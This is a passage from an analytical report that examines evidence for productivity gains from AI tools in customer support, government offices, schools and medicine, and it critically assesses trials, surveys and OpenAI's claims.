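Some of the difference by skill could be regression to the mean, which also complicated the comparison among consultants because luck affected their earlier scores. But the researchers found that output also rose in the top group after the assistant arrived, when regression to the mean should have lowered it. The results by experience are even more reassuring, since a worker's starting date does not depend on luck.

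Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that weaker workers gained most because the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, whose chats had carried extra weight in its training. To test this, they measured how similar the workers' messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the assistant, the similarity between strong and weak workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the weaker workers changed their writing more. For comparison, messages by the same worker in different months before the rollout had a similarity of 0.67, so the increase closed about half of the gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because customers' questions also affect what workers write.

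The fifth of workers who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained about 25%, compared with 10% for the fifth who followed them least. Workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so these groups may have differed in other ways. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where chats became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Even novices know how to reset a password, but few have dealt with an unusual tax question, and the assistant had enough past chats to help with it.

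Outages of the assistant made it possible to test whether workers had learned from it. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it, and the benefit grew with the number of months they had used it. Workers who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. Dependence on the tool seems unlikely to explain this pattern. However, outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and customers who wrote in during outages may have had different problems than usual.

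The strongest workers followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work slipped a little. This is a longer-term concern because if they stop writing original answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. The researchers saw no decline in the model during the study, but the study was short.

### Customers and staff turnover

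Customers' messages became friendlier. Their average tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager, which had occurred in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. But in surveys afterwards, customers were no more willing to recommend the worker, so the assistant may have improved the mood of the conversation more than the value of the help.

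Among workers with less than six months in the job, the share who left fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. Turnover is expensive in this industry. By one estimate, 60% of workers leave each year, and replacing one in the United States costs $10,000 to $20,000. Output per hour does not capture the savings from lower turnover. But the evidence is weaker than for speed, because a worker leaves only once and the researchers could not compare the same person before and after getting the assistant. If managers gave the assistant to people they expected to stay, the estimated drop in departures is too large.

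In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI at a meal delivery company improved the mood of agents who handled only chats, especially newer and weaker ones. It worsened the mood of agents who also worked in other channels. The suggested reason is that help with chats made the rest of the job feel harder.

### A larger trial of AI suggestions

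*Generative AI at Work* covers one company with a fairly stable product and a large archive of chats to train the assistant on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the company could answer the same questions in 12% fewer hours, but they had no data on whether it cut staff or served more customers. Results might well differ for other kinds of support, as they did at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer.

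For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about six seconds. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem, normally 38%, did not change.

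Several differences help explain the much smaller gain. Alibaba's chats last under eight minutes, and its assistant helped only at the start, with identifying the problem and proposing a solution. Workers used it in about a fifth of chats. If they had used it in every chat, chats would have been an estimated 4.2% shorter, which is still only half the reduction at the software company. Alibaba's rules also fix which remedies workers may offer, so better-worded messages can't get customers a refund that the rules forbid.

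Weaker workers again gained most. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. These figures look too large. If each fifth has equal weight and the statistically insignificant effect in the fourth is treated as zero, the average is about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall effect. Either the weakest workers had little weight in the overall figure, or regression to the mean has exaggerated the difference between the groups, since the researchers grouped workers by their earlier ratings.

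There is other evidence that the best workers did worse with the assistant. Their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to contact support again. The top workers who used the assistant also spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of a conversation. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. Blind trust in its suggestions is an unlikely cause, because top workers used it less than anyone else.

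### Systems that answer customers themselves

In a randomised trial in August 2024, Alibaba tested a system that talks to customers directly while a worker supervises. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the trial, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Only 5.8% of the chats were standard enough for the system. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within a week.

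The system finished about a third of its chats without human help. In the rest, a worker stepped in, either by choice or because monitoring software alerted them. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of the system's chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person stepped in | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
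| Software called a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | Possibly lower |
| Software called a worker because the customer was unhappy | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |

Chats were not randomly assigned to these groups, so these comparisons are less reliable than the overall result. Chats that needed no person were probably easier to begin with, and some of the unhappy customers would have been unhappy with a person too. Still, customers whose chats the system finished alone gave low ratings but did not come back more often, so they seem to have disliked the manner of the help more than its outcome. When workers took over from the system with an unhappy customer, they also wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers, perhaps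 because they thought they could no longer satisfy the customer.

Chat length is a poor measure of labour when an AI assistant writes the replies. A chat that no worker takes over needs only some supervision, so working time could fall by more than chat duration. But these chats made up only about 2% of the total (a third of 5.8%), which limited the possible saving in 2024. The chats that people still handled alone also became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, apparently because workers could pay more attention to them.

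AI has done better at answering shoppers' questions before they buy. In Fang, Yuan and colleagues' *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a large online retailer randomly gave some shoppers a chatbot, while others got a message that no live help was available. Spending was 16.3% higher with the chatbot. Since the alternative was no service, this shows the value of answering questions more than any advantage of AI over people. In further trials, the chatbot did about as well as human staff. A chatbot that could pass customers to a person brought in 11.5% more than staff alone, though the evidence for that difference is weak. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two others consulted for it.

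A newer trial had similar results. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports that Javo, a sales system trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, raised revenue per visitor by 10% across 85 websites compared with having no such system. The trial found no significant advantage over human sales staff but ruled out a shortfall of more than 7%. Each conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. If the cost is similarly low elsewhere, such systems do not need to sell better than people to make economic sense.

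The boldest claim about labour comes from the US health system WellSpan, where an AI system answers calls to primary care practices. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that the system handled more than half of all appointments made by phone and talked for 850 hours a week. The paper equates this with 28 full-time staff and a doubling of productivity. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. Hours of talk are also a doubtful measure of labour saved, because a system that took longer over each call would appear to replace more people. The call centres had been short of staff and had covered only half of the practices, so much of the benefit probably came from calls that nobody would otherwise have answered.

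### Companies that reversed staff cuts

Some employers cut support jobs and then changed their minds. Commonwealth Bank of Australia eliminated 45 customer service roles in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, and reversed the decision on 21 August, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and managers were asking people to work overtime. The bank later admitted it had been wrong to consider the roles redundant.

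Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant could do the work of about 700 support staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later acknowledged that focusing too much on costs had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began hiring support staff again in 2025, but IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that the company still uses AI for routine enquiries. The rehiring is therefore evidence that Klarna cut too many support staff, but it does not show that the assistant saved no labour.

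The chatbot at Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, handles about 47% of customer enquiries. This freed up staff time, and the company retrained many support workers as interior design advisers. The retraining raises productivity if the advice brings in sales the company would not otherwise have made.

Such cuts may be less common than the headlines suggest. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 heads of customer service, and only 20% had reduced staffing because of AI, according to MHL News' *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* (2026). Most reported serving more customers with a steady headcount. That could be a productivity gain from AI, but longer queues or better help pages could also explain it.

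## Time savings reported by civil servants and teachers

OpenAI's figures for government services and education are self-reported. Civil servants in Pennsylvania estimated that ChatGPT saved them 95 minutes a day, and US teachers who use AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. Both estimates are probably too high. Randomised trials in English schools suggest that AI saves teachers time, but less than they tend to think. Weaker evidence from government suggests the same about civil servants.

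### Pennsylvania's pilot

*Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) is the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's own account of the trial. For a year from March 2024, the state gave 175 employees in 14 agencies access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that an organisation buys and administers for its staff. The employees included lawyers and construction project managers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

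All the participants were volunteers. In January 2024 the state emailed an invitation to everyone in its Office of Administration and chose a first group with a range of jobs. The remaining volunteers joined later, along with people from other agencies. Participants tended to be between 35 and 54 and to have a postgraduate degree, though 48% had never used ChatGPT. The state warned that they did not represent its workforce and that their experiences could not be used to predict those of other employees.

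Participants filled in a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks, and another at the end of the pilot. The 95 minutes come from this final survey, in which people looked back and estimated their average daily saving. At most 136 of the 175 licence holders answered it, because the other 39 gave no survey feedback. If those 39 saved no time, the average for all licence holders falls to 74 minutes.

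OpenAI described the savings in its announcement as time on "rote tasks", but only some of what people did was rote. Writing and drafting emails made up 36% of the uses they reported, research and exploring ideas 27%, summarising 13%, and coding and spreadsheets 8%. In the state's best example, staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 IT policies, totalling over 500 pages, into 34. But participants also mentioned writing, brainstorming and summarising most often when ChatGPT disappointed them. One person asked it for relevant court cases and found that they either did not exist or did not contain the law it had described.

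### Whether 95 minutes a day adds up to a working day

Mousicos calculated that saving 95 minutes a day gives people an extra eight-hour workday each week, but this requires them to save that much every workday. The state's wording doesn't make clear whether they did. Its report refers simply to daily minutes, while its press release, *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI*, gives the figure as 95 minutes per day "while using ChatGPT". *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon*, published by Carnegie Mellon University, which advised on the pilot, uses almost the same phrase. Either phrase could refer only to the days on which people used the tool.

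The difference matters because many participants did not use ChatGPT regularly. The state classed 48% as sporadic users, who turned to it only when they needed it. Another 48% used it consistently, and 4% had never used it or had stopped, a figure the state considers too low because such people tend to ignore surveys. If consistent users opened ChatGPT every workday and sporadic users two days a week, and the 95 minutes apply only to days of use, the average participant saved about 5.3 hours a week instead of nearly eight.

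The estimated saving of 95 minutes a day also looks high next to the 35 minutes a day that participants thought they spent using ChatGPT. If the tasks took no other time, ChatGPT cut them from 130 minutes to 35, or by 73%. The largest average cut on any assignment in the experiments with lawyers and consultants was 37%. Pennsylvania's staff presumably also worked on these tasks outside ChatGPT, so the true cut was smaller than 73%, but then the tasks must have filled a large part of the day. At the consultants' rate of 25%, saving 95 minutes would require 380 minutes of suitable work a day, or more than six hours.

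Some tasks became very quick, taking less than 15 minutes in 58% of the cases that participants found most helpful. When asked for an average months later, people probably remember such successes better than ordinary days. Participants had also expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average, but reported using it for only half as many.

*Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (NC Department of State Treasurer, 2025) reports a lower average saving in North Carolina, of 30 to 60 minutes a day or somewhat more. This estimate also comes from surveys. The share of participants who had a positive experience was 85%, the same as in Pennsylvania, even though the two pilots' estimates of time saved were quite different.

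Pennsylvania may have got good value even if the reported saving of 95 minutes a day is far too high. The state paid $108,000 for licences, training and support (Spotlight PA, 2025), or about $617 per participant. If an hour of a civil servant's time costs $50, each participant had to save a little over 12 hours to recoup that amount. This would take eight working days at 95 minutes a day, or 78 at a tenth of that rate. But the state recovers the money only if participants put the freed time to use, which the pilot did not measure.

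### The survey of US teachers

The teacher survey has a much better sample. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), produced with the Walton Family Foundation, surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers online between 18 March and 11 April 2025. They belonged to the RAND American Teacher Panel, which recruits teachers by random sampling. Gallup weighted the answers to match the profession by school type, experience, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics. The margin of error for the whole sample is 2.5 percentage points.

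Gallup found that 60% of teachers had used an AI tool for work that school year, and 32% used one at least weekly. The 5.9 hours are the average saving for the weekly users, roughly 700 of the teachers in the survey. OpenAI's announcement and Mousicos both omitted that the figure covers only weekly users, which gave the impression that teachers in general save nearly six hours.

Gallup calculated the total from teachers' estimates for individual tasks. It first asked teachers which tasks they used AI for at least monthly and whether AI saved time on each, added time or made no difference. Teachers then estimated the weekly hours saved or lost on each task, to the nearest half hour. Gallup removed the highest and lowest 2.5% of answers and added up the hours for six tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, adapting materials for particular students, grading and feedback, analysing students'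 progress, and administrative work.

This method is more careful than asking for a single number, because teachers could report that working with AI took them more time, and Gallup subtracted those hours. But half-hour steps are coarse for small savings. A teacher who saves ten minutes a week on worksheets should round down to zero but, having just told Gallup that AI saves time, may well enter half an hour. Over six tasks, such rounding could add an hour or more to the weekly total.

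The claim of "six weeks a year" follows from the length of the school year. Gallup multiplied 5.9 hours by the average of 37.4 contracted weeks, which gives 221 hours, and divided by 37.5 contracted hours a week:

5.9 × 37.4 / 37.5 = 5.9 weeks.

Because 37.4 and 37.5 are nearly equal, the number of hours saved per week is about the same as the number of weeks saved per year. But Gallup notes in the same report that teachers say they work about 50 hours a week. In 50-hour weeks, the saving is 4.4 weeks a year.

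The average saving across all teachers is much smaller. The 32% who used AI weekly saved 5.9 hours a week each, which comes to 0.32 × 5.9 = 1.9 hours per teacher. Another 28% used AI less often, and Gallup estimates that monthly users saved 2.9 hours a week. If all of the 28% saved that much, the average would be 2.7 hours, but this is an upper limit because many of them used AI less than once a month.

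Gallup also published the average time saved per teacher, which was 2.3 hours a week in schools with a policy on AI and 1.7 in schools without one. Only 19% of teachers work in a school with a policy, so the overall average is about 1.8. If the teachers estimated correctly, AI saved the average teacher about two hours a week (roughly 4% of a 50-hour week), or about two weeks a year.

Gallup wrongly describes the saving in schools with a policy as 26% greater. In fact 2.3 is 35% more than 1.7, and 26% is the gap as a share of the larger number. The comparison also doesn't show that writing a policy saves time, since schools with many keen users may be more likely to write one.

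Some teachers told Gallup that they spent the freed time on better feedback or more individual lessons, and others said they got home earlier. A teacher who does the same work in fewer evenings is more productive per hour worked, but the school gets no additional teaching. Statistics that use contracted hours would not show the gain because they leave out evening work.

### Why workers misjudge the time they save

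Workers can underestimate or overestimate how long a task would have taken without AI, but after seeing a chatbot write a page in ten seconds, they may forget how quickly they used to write one themselves and guess too high.

The error can be large, as results for Aila show. Aila is an AI lesson planner from Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies teaching materials to English schools. In *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*, Booth reported Oak's finding that about 60 teachers saved around three and a half hours a week on lesson planning. In a later randomised trial, teachers without Aila spent only three hours and 19 minutes a week on all their lesson preparation, so they could not have saved three and a half hours even if Aila had done all of it. The trial measured a saving of 49 minutes, though the 60 teachers may have had more planning to do than those in the trial.

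People who volunteer for a pilot tend to like new tools and to do work the tools can help with, so they may save more time than their colleagues would. They may also exaggerate their savings, especially if they hope to keep their licence. Those who lose interest are less likely to answer the final survey, which raises the average further. OpenAI's later survey of 9,000 workers also relied on users' own estimates.

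Estimates can also leave out time that people spend because of the tool. Participants in Pennsylvania described trying to follow invented links, asking the same question several times, and doing a job by hand after giving up on a PDF. Others said they were too busy to learn how to use ChatGPT. A worker who is thinking about the finished email may not count this extra time, and a survey of users can't capture the time a colleague spends correcting a bad draft.

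### Randomised trials in English schools

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of ChatGPT in lesson planning. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research on teaching, commissioned the trial. It covered 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 schools, over ten weeks in the summer term of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools, so colleagues who share materials were in the same group. One group used ChatGPT with an online guide, and the other agreed not to use generative AI.

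Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these science lessons, while the others spent 81.5, so the saving was 25.3 minutes, or 31%. A panel of experts who did not know which materials came from the ChatGPT group saw no sign of lower quality. Schools Week reported that teachers had used the tool for tasks such as writing quizzes, finding ideas for activities and adapting existing materials to particular pupils.

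The trial also relied on self-reporting, as teachers recorded their preparation time in weekly diaries, according to its entry in ISRCTN, a public register of trials. But it compared teachers using ChatGPT with a group working without AI, which avoids the surveys' largest weakness, that people had to imagine how long their work would take without AI. A smaller weakness remains because the teachers knew which group they were in, and some with ChatGPT may have recorded less time because they expected to save it.

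The 25 minutes do not directly contradict Gallup's 5.9 hours, because the trial covered one subject in two year groups, while Gallup asked about six kinds of work across all of a teacher's classes. The percentages are easier to compare. If AI saves 31% of the time on a task, a teacher would have to use it for tasks that normally take about 19 hours a week to save 5.9 hours. That is possible in a 50-hour week, but 19 hours is a lot for paperwork, grading and worksheets, and most teachers in Gallup's survey did not use AI for all of these.

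Tes' *Oak's AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reported that the foundation's trial of Aila ran in the autumn term of 2025 and that its results came out on 6 October 2026. The trial included 464 primary school teachers in 108 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*. The comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila, so the trial tested what Aila adds for teachers who may already use ChatGPT. Teachers with Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 24% less than the comparison group, and their materials were no worse.

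The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* shows that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week. For those lessons alone to account for the 24% cut in total preparation time, they would normally have to take more than four times as long to prepare as the others, and Aila would have to reduce that time to zero. Teachers did use Aila mainly for lessons they had to plan from scratch, which take longest, and they may have reused the results. But some of the saving probably had other causes, such as other AI tools or teachers paying more attention to how long they spent.

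The trial is still useful evidence if either explanation is right. Because assignment was random, being asked to use Aila probably did reduce the time teachers recorded. Teachers who used it more also saved more. But it is unclear how much of the 49 minutes was due to the software.

In both trials, use fell over the ten weeks. Of the teachers given Aila, 81% tried it at least once, but fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching. Many preferred other AI tools or their existing lesson plans. New teachers and those less sure of their subject benefited most, much like the newer workers in customer support. If use keeps falling after a trial ends, the annual saving will be smaller than the ten-week results suggest.

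### Copilot in the British civil service

The British government has produced several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, but no public trial in government matches the ones in schools. The evaluations cover the same period at the end of 2024 but use different methods, so comparing them helps show how much the method affects the results.

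The largest study is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for three months. Users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. They chose from bands from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the researchers used the middle of each band except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. That cap makes the average a little too low. There was no comparison group, and only 7,115 people answered. If everyone else saved nothing, the average per licence was about nine minutes a day.

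Those who answered the survey seem to have been keener than most, as 82% of them used Copilot at least several times a week. At the Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, Microsoft's records show that 64% of licence holders used it at least once in an average week. They averaged 1.14 actions per working day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to save 26 minutes a day.

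The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) added a comparison group in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. The department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff in similar grades and business areas who had no licence. After adjusting for age, job, interest in AI and other differences, the researchers estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But they had no measurements from before the trial. Staff also got licences by volunteering or being nominated by a colleague, and the adjustment can't remove differences between the groups that the survey didn't ask about.

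The department's estimates include 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails, which already total 51. The 19 minutes therefore look like an average over the eight tasks rather than a daily total, and not everyone does every task every day. The trial did not include Jobcentre staff, so it provides no evidence on the department's dealings with the public.

### From diaries to useful work

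The smallest and most revealing of these evaluations is *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), for which the Department for Business and Trade asked its licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

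The department could then correct the estimates. For example, if someone spent half an hour on a picture and never used it, the researchers counted half an hour lost, whatever saving the person had reported. They also counted as lost any time people spent on tasks they did only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After removing unused output | After also counting extra tasks as lost time |
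|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Multiplying these per-task averages by the number of times staff recorded each task, and dividing by the 300 diaries, gives a rough saving per person. The saving is about 56 minutes a day as reported, about 47 after removing unused output, and about 24 after counting extra tasks as lost time. The last correction is probably too harsh, since a task that nobody would have done without AI can still be worth doing, but a large part of the reported saving depends on how one values such tasks.

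The diaries still came mostly from volunteers. The department had given about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, but they returned only 18% of the diaries. Volunteers were about twice as likely to respond. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, although this comparison includes only the randomly chosen staff who were interested enough to keep a diary.

The department then watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. The Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. Emails took about the same time with or without Copilot. Copilot users made presentation slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. Copilot users were slower and less accurate in the Excel task.

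With two or three people in each group, the differences could easily be due to individual skill. But the Excel result contradicts the diaries, where data analysis had one of the largest reported time savings. The department concluded that the observed tasks followed similar trends to the diaries and that bias was therefore small. This conclusion is too generous, because the results for two of the four tasks did not match the diaries.

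The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because productivity was not a main aim and the department collected little data on it. Some staff said they had spent the saved time on policy work and strategy, while others used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

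To find out whether saved time raises output, a government would have to count what staff produce, such as permits issued or benefit claims decided correctly. Large rollouts make the question easier to answer. In February 2026, Massachusetts announced that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 executive-branch employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If agencies receive such a tool at different times, their records could allow the kind of comparison Brynjolfsson and colleagues made in customer support.

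### Where workers find AI useful

Workers can report whether they used ChatGPT, and what they used it for, without having to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Gallup's sample gives good evidence that about a third of US public school teachers were using AI weekly in spring 2025, and that more of them used it to prepare lessons (37% at least monthly) than to grade work (16%) or analyse data about students (12%).

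Use has probably grown since, at least in Britain. Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* cites a National Education Union survey in which 76% of teachers used AI for their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The most common purpose was creating resources (61%), followed by lesson planning (41%) and administration (38%).

The surveys' estimates of time saved differ widely, but civil servants in both Pennsylvania and Britain found AI most useful for drafting and summarising text. Participants in Pennsylvania had trouble with images and citations, while staff at the Department for Business and Trade had trouble with scheduling and slides. British staff in policy and legal work found that Copilot missed nuances they cared about. Employers can use these answers to decide who should get a licence and what to teach them, even without knowing whether the average saving is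 20 minutes or 90.

Users' own reports can also reveal benefits that timing tasks would miss. A deaf or hard-of-hearing employee may follow a meeting with less strain if Copilot records the details, and one such user at the Department for Business and Trade said they could relax enough to take a sip of water. Neurodivergent staff there were more likely to recommend Copilot. The statistical evidence for this is modest, because the department tested many groups and some differences would appear by chance, but interviews with users who have dyslexia or ADHD support it.

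Surveys also show what stops people from using AI. Some of Pennsylvania's participants forgot that ChatGPT was available, and others were unsure which information they could enter, although the state had issued guidance. In Gallup's survey, 68% of teachers had received no training on AI from their school or district. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff who spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot, while the official training made little difference. Practice may have increased their satisfaction, or people who already liked Copilot may have chosen to practise more.

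## OpenAI's later surveys and case reports by sector

In 2025, OpenAI extended its claims about productivity beyond the original five fields in two more documents. Its August report on California added environment, healthcare, agriculture and chip manufacturing. In December, OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) presented a survey of 9,000 workers and compared nine sectors among the company's own customers. The two documents show that organisations in many sectors are trying AI, but not how much AI has raised any sector's productivity.

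### The California examples

The California report has a chapter titled "Sector-Level Productivity Gains", but only two of its examples include a measured gain in speed or output. OpenAI does not link any of the examples to ChatGPT. This is consistent with the report's title, which refers to "AI-powered" productivity, while the July report's title used "ChatGPT-powered".

| Example | Stage | Outcome measured | AI system |
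|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente's note-taking tool | Ten weeks of use by 3,442 doctors | Time spent on notes | Vendor not named |
| Earthquake detection | Test on old recordings from Japan | Earthquakes found, speed | Stanford's own model |
| Cedars-Sinai's virtual care | In use, with a study of 461 visits | Quality of treatment advice | K Health |
| Wildfire forecasting and detection | Research and early products | None given | Several, including one from IBM and NASA |
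| Orchard robots | Trials | None given | Bonsai Robotics |
| Tomato harvest | Research | None given | Forecasting models at UC Davis |
| Bosch chip plant | Plan | None | Not specified |

The largest measured gain is in earthquake detection. A Stanford model that looks for faint signals in recordings of ground movement found more than 21,000 earthquakes in five weeks of Japanese data, 2.5 times as many as human analysts had found, and needed only 18 of the 57 measuring stations. OpenAI says the model does months of expert work in 20 minutes. The recordings were 20 years old and came from the area around Tottori, according to Stanford's *AI detects hidden earthquakes*. The result is impressive, but it covers one task in seismology, predates ChatGPT by about two years, and does not show that anyone in California became more productive.

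OpenAI combined two unrelated numbers when it wrote that an AI platform at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, had handled 42,000 patient encounters and given "optimal" treatment recommendations 77% of the time. The 77% comes from a study of only 461 visits, described in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). The 42,000 is the number of patients who had used the service since it began, according to the American Hospital Association's *Cedars-Sinai's AI tool offers 24/7 patient support, shows promising results*.

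The AI did well in that study, as only 67% of the doctors' own decisions earned the top rating. However, the doctors had to scroll down to see its advice, and the researchers don't know whether they did. The study compared the quality of decisions, not the time doctors spent, so it can't support OpenAI's claim that the system frees doctors for complex cases. K Health, which developed the AI, funded the research.

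In its Bosch example, OpenAI wrote that a planned $1.9 billion chip plant in Roseville would rely on AI for maintenance and quality analysis and would support 1,700 jobs. The page it links to, the City of Roseville's *Bosch to receive up to $225 million in proposed CHIPS Act funding* (2024), mentions neither AI nor 1,700 jobs. *More jobs, more manufacturing coming to California* (2024), a statement by the Office of the Governor of California, gives the same number, but as an upper limit that includes construction workers. By July 2026 Bosch was making sample chips in Roseville with just over 300 employees, according to the City of Roseville's *Bosch announces $225 million direct funding agreement* (2026). Jobs are also an odd measure of productivity, because employing more people for the same output lowers productivity.

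The orchard robots were further along. When their maker raised $15 million in 2025, it had run trials in almond, pistachio and walnut orchards in the United States and Australia, according to an article on Bonsai Robotics' website. OpenAI gives the size of the funding round but not how many hours of work the robots save. The funding shows that investors expect a gain, but it isn't evidence that farmers have had one.

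### Note-taking tools in medicine

Kaiser's tool is the most informative of the California examples, because doctors used it in ordinary appointments and researchers have since measured the effects of similar tools elsewhere. These tools, called AI scribes, transcribe the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a medical note for the doctor to edit. Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2024) describe Kaiser's rollout in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation*. Kaiser's medical group in Northern California offered the tool to 10,000 doctors and other staff in October 2023. Over ten weeks, 3,442 doctors used it in 303,266 appointments, an average of 88 per doctor, or fewer than two per working day.

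OpenAI wrote that the tool had brought "significant reductions" in note-taking time, without giving their size. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025), a review of six studies, reports the figures. Time spent on notes per appointment fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for doctors who used the tool, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for doctors who did not. Subtracting the second change from the first, as in the customer support study, leaves a saving of 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, per appointment. If these averages include the many appointments in which doctors left the tool off, the saving was probably larger when they turned it on.

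*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 238 doctors. Doctors who got a scribe called Nabla reduced their time on notes by 9.5% compared with doctors who got none. Those who got Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Doctors used Nabla in only about 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, notes for those visits took about a third less time.

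The best evidence on what doctors do with the saved time comes from a study of more than 1,800 clinicians with AI scribes and 6,770 without, at five US hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians with scribes spent 13 fewer minutes a day on medical records and saw half a patient more per week. If a visit takes 30 minutes, about 15 of the 65 minutes they saved each week went to extra visits. The additional revenue was $167 a month per clinician. Doctors may have spent the rest of the time on their existing patients, which could well be worthwhile.

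### The survey of 9,000 workers

The December report covers OpenAI's own products. It combines usage records from business customers with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Three quarters of the workers said AI had improved the speed or quality of their work, and ChatGPT Enterprise users said it saved them 40 to 60 minutes "per active day".

An active day is presumably one on which the person uses ChatGPT. OpenAI dropped the word "active" in the report's summary and in the accompanying announcement. Someone who uses ChatGPT every working day saves 3.3 to 5 hours a week, while someone who uses it two days a week saves 1.3 to 2 hours. By the formula given earlier, if both fill the saved time with equal work at the new pace, the first person becomes 9% to 14% more productive and the second 3% to 5%. OpenAI does not report how many days a week its respondents used ChatGPT.

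Press accounts broadened the claim further. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* applied the saving of 40 to 60 minutes to "the average worker", but the figure comes from workers at companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, and companies that find the product useless can cancel. Suppose ten companies of equal size subscribe, and workers at five of them save an hour a day while workers at the other five save nothing. If those last five cancel, the average saving among the remaining customers will be an hour, although it was half an hour across all ten. The figure also has the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

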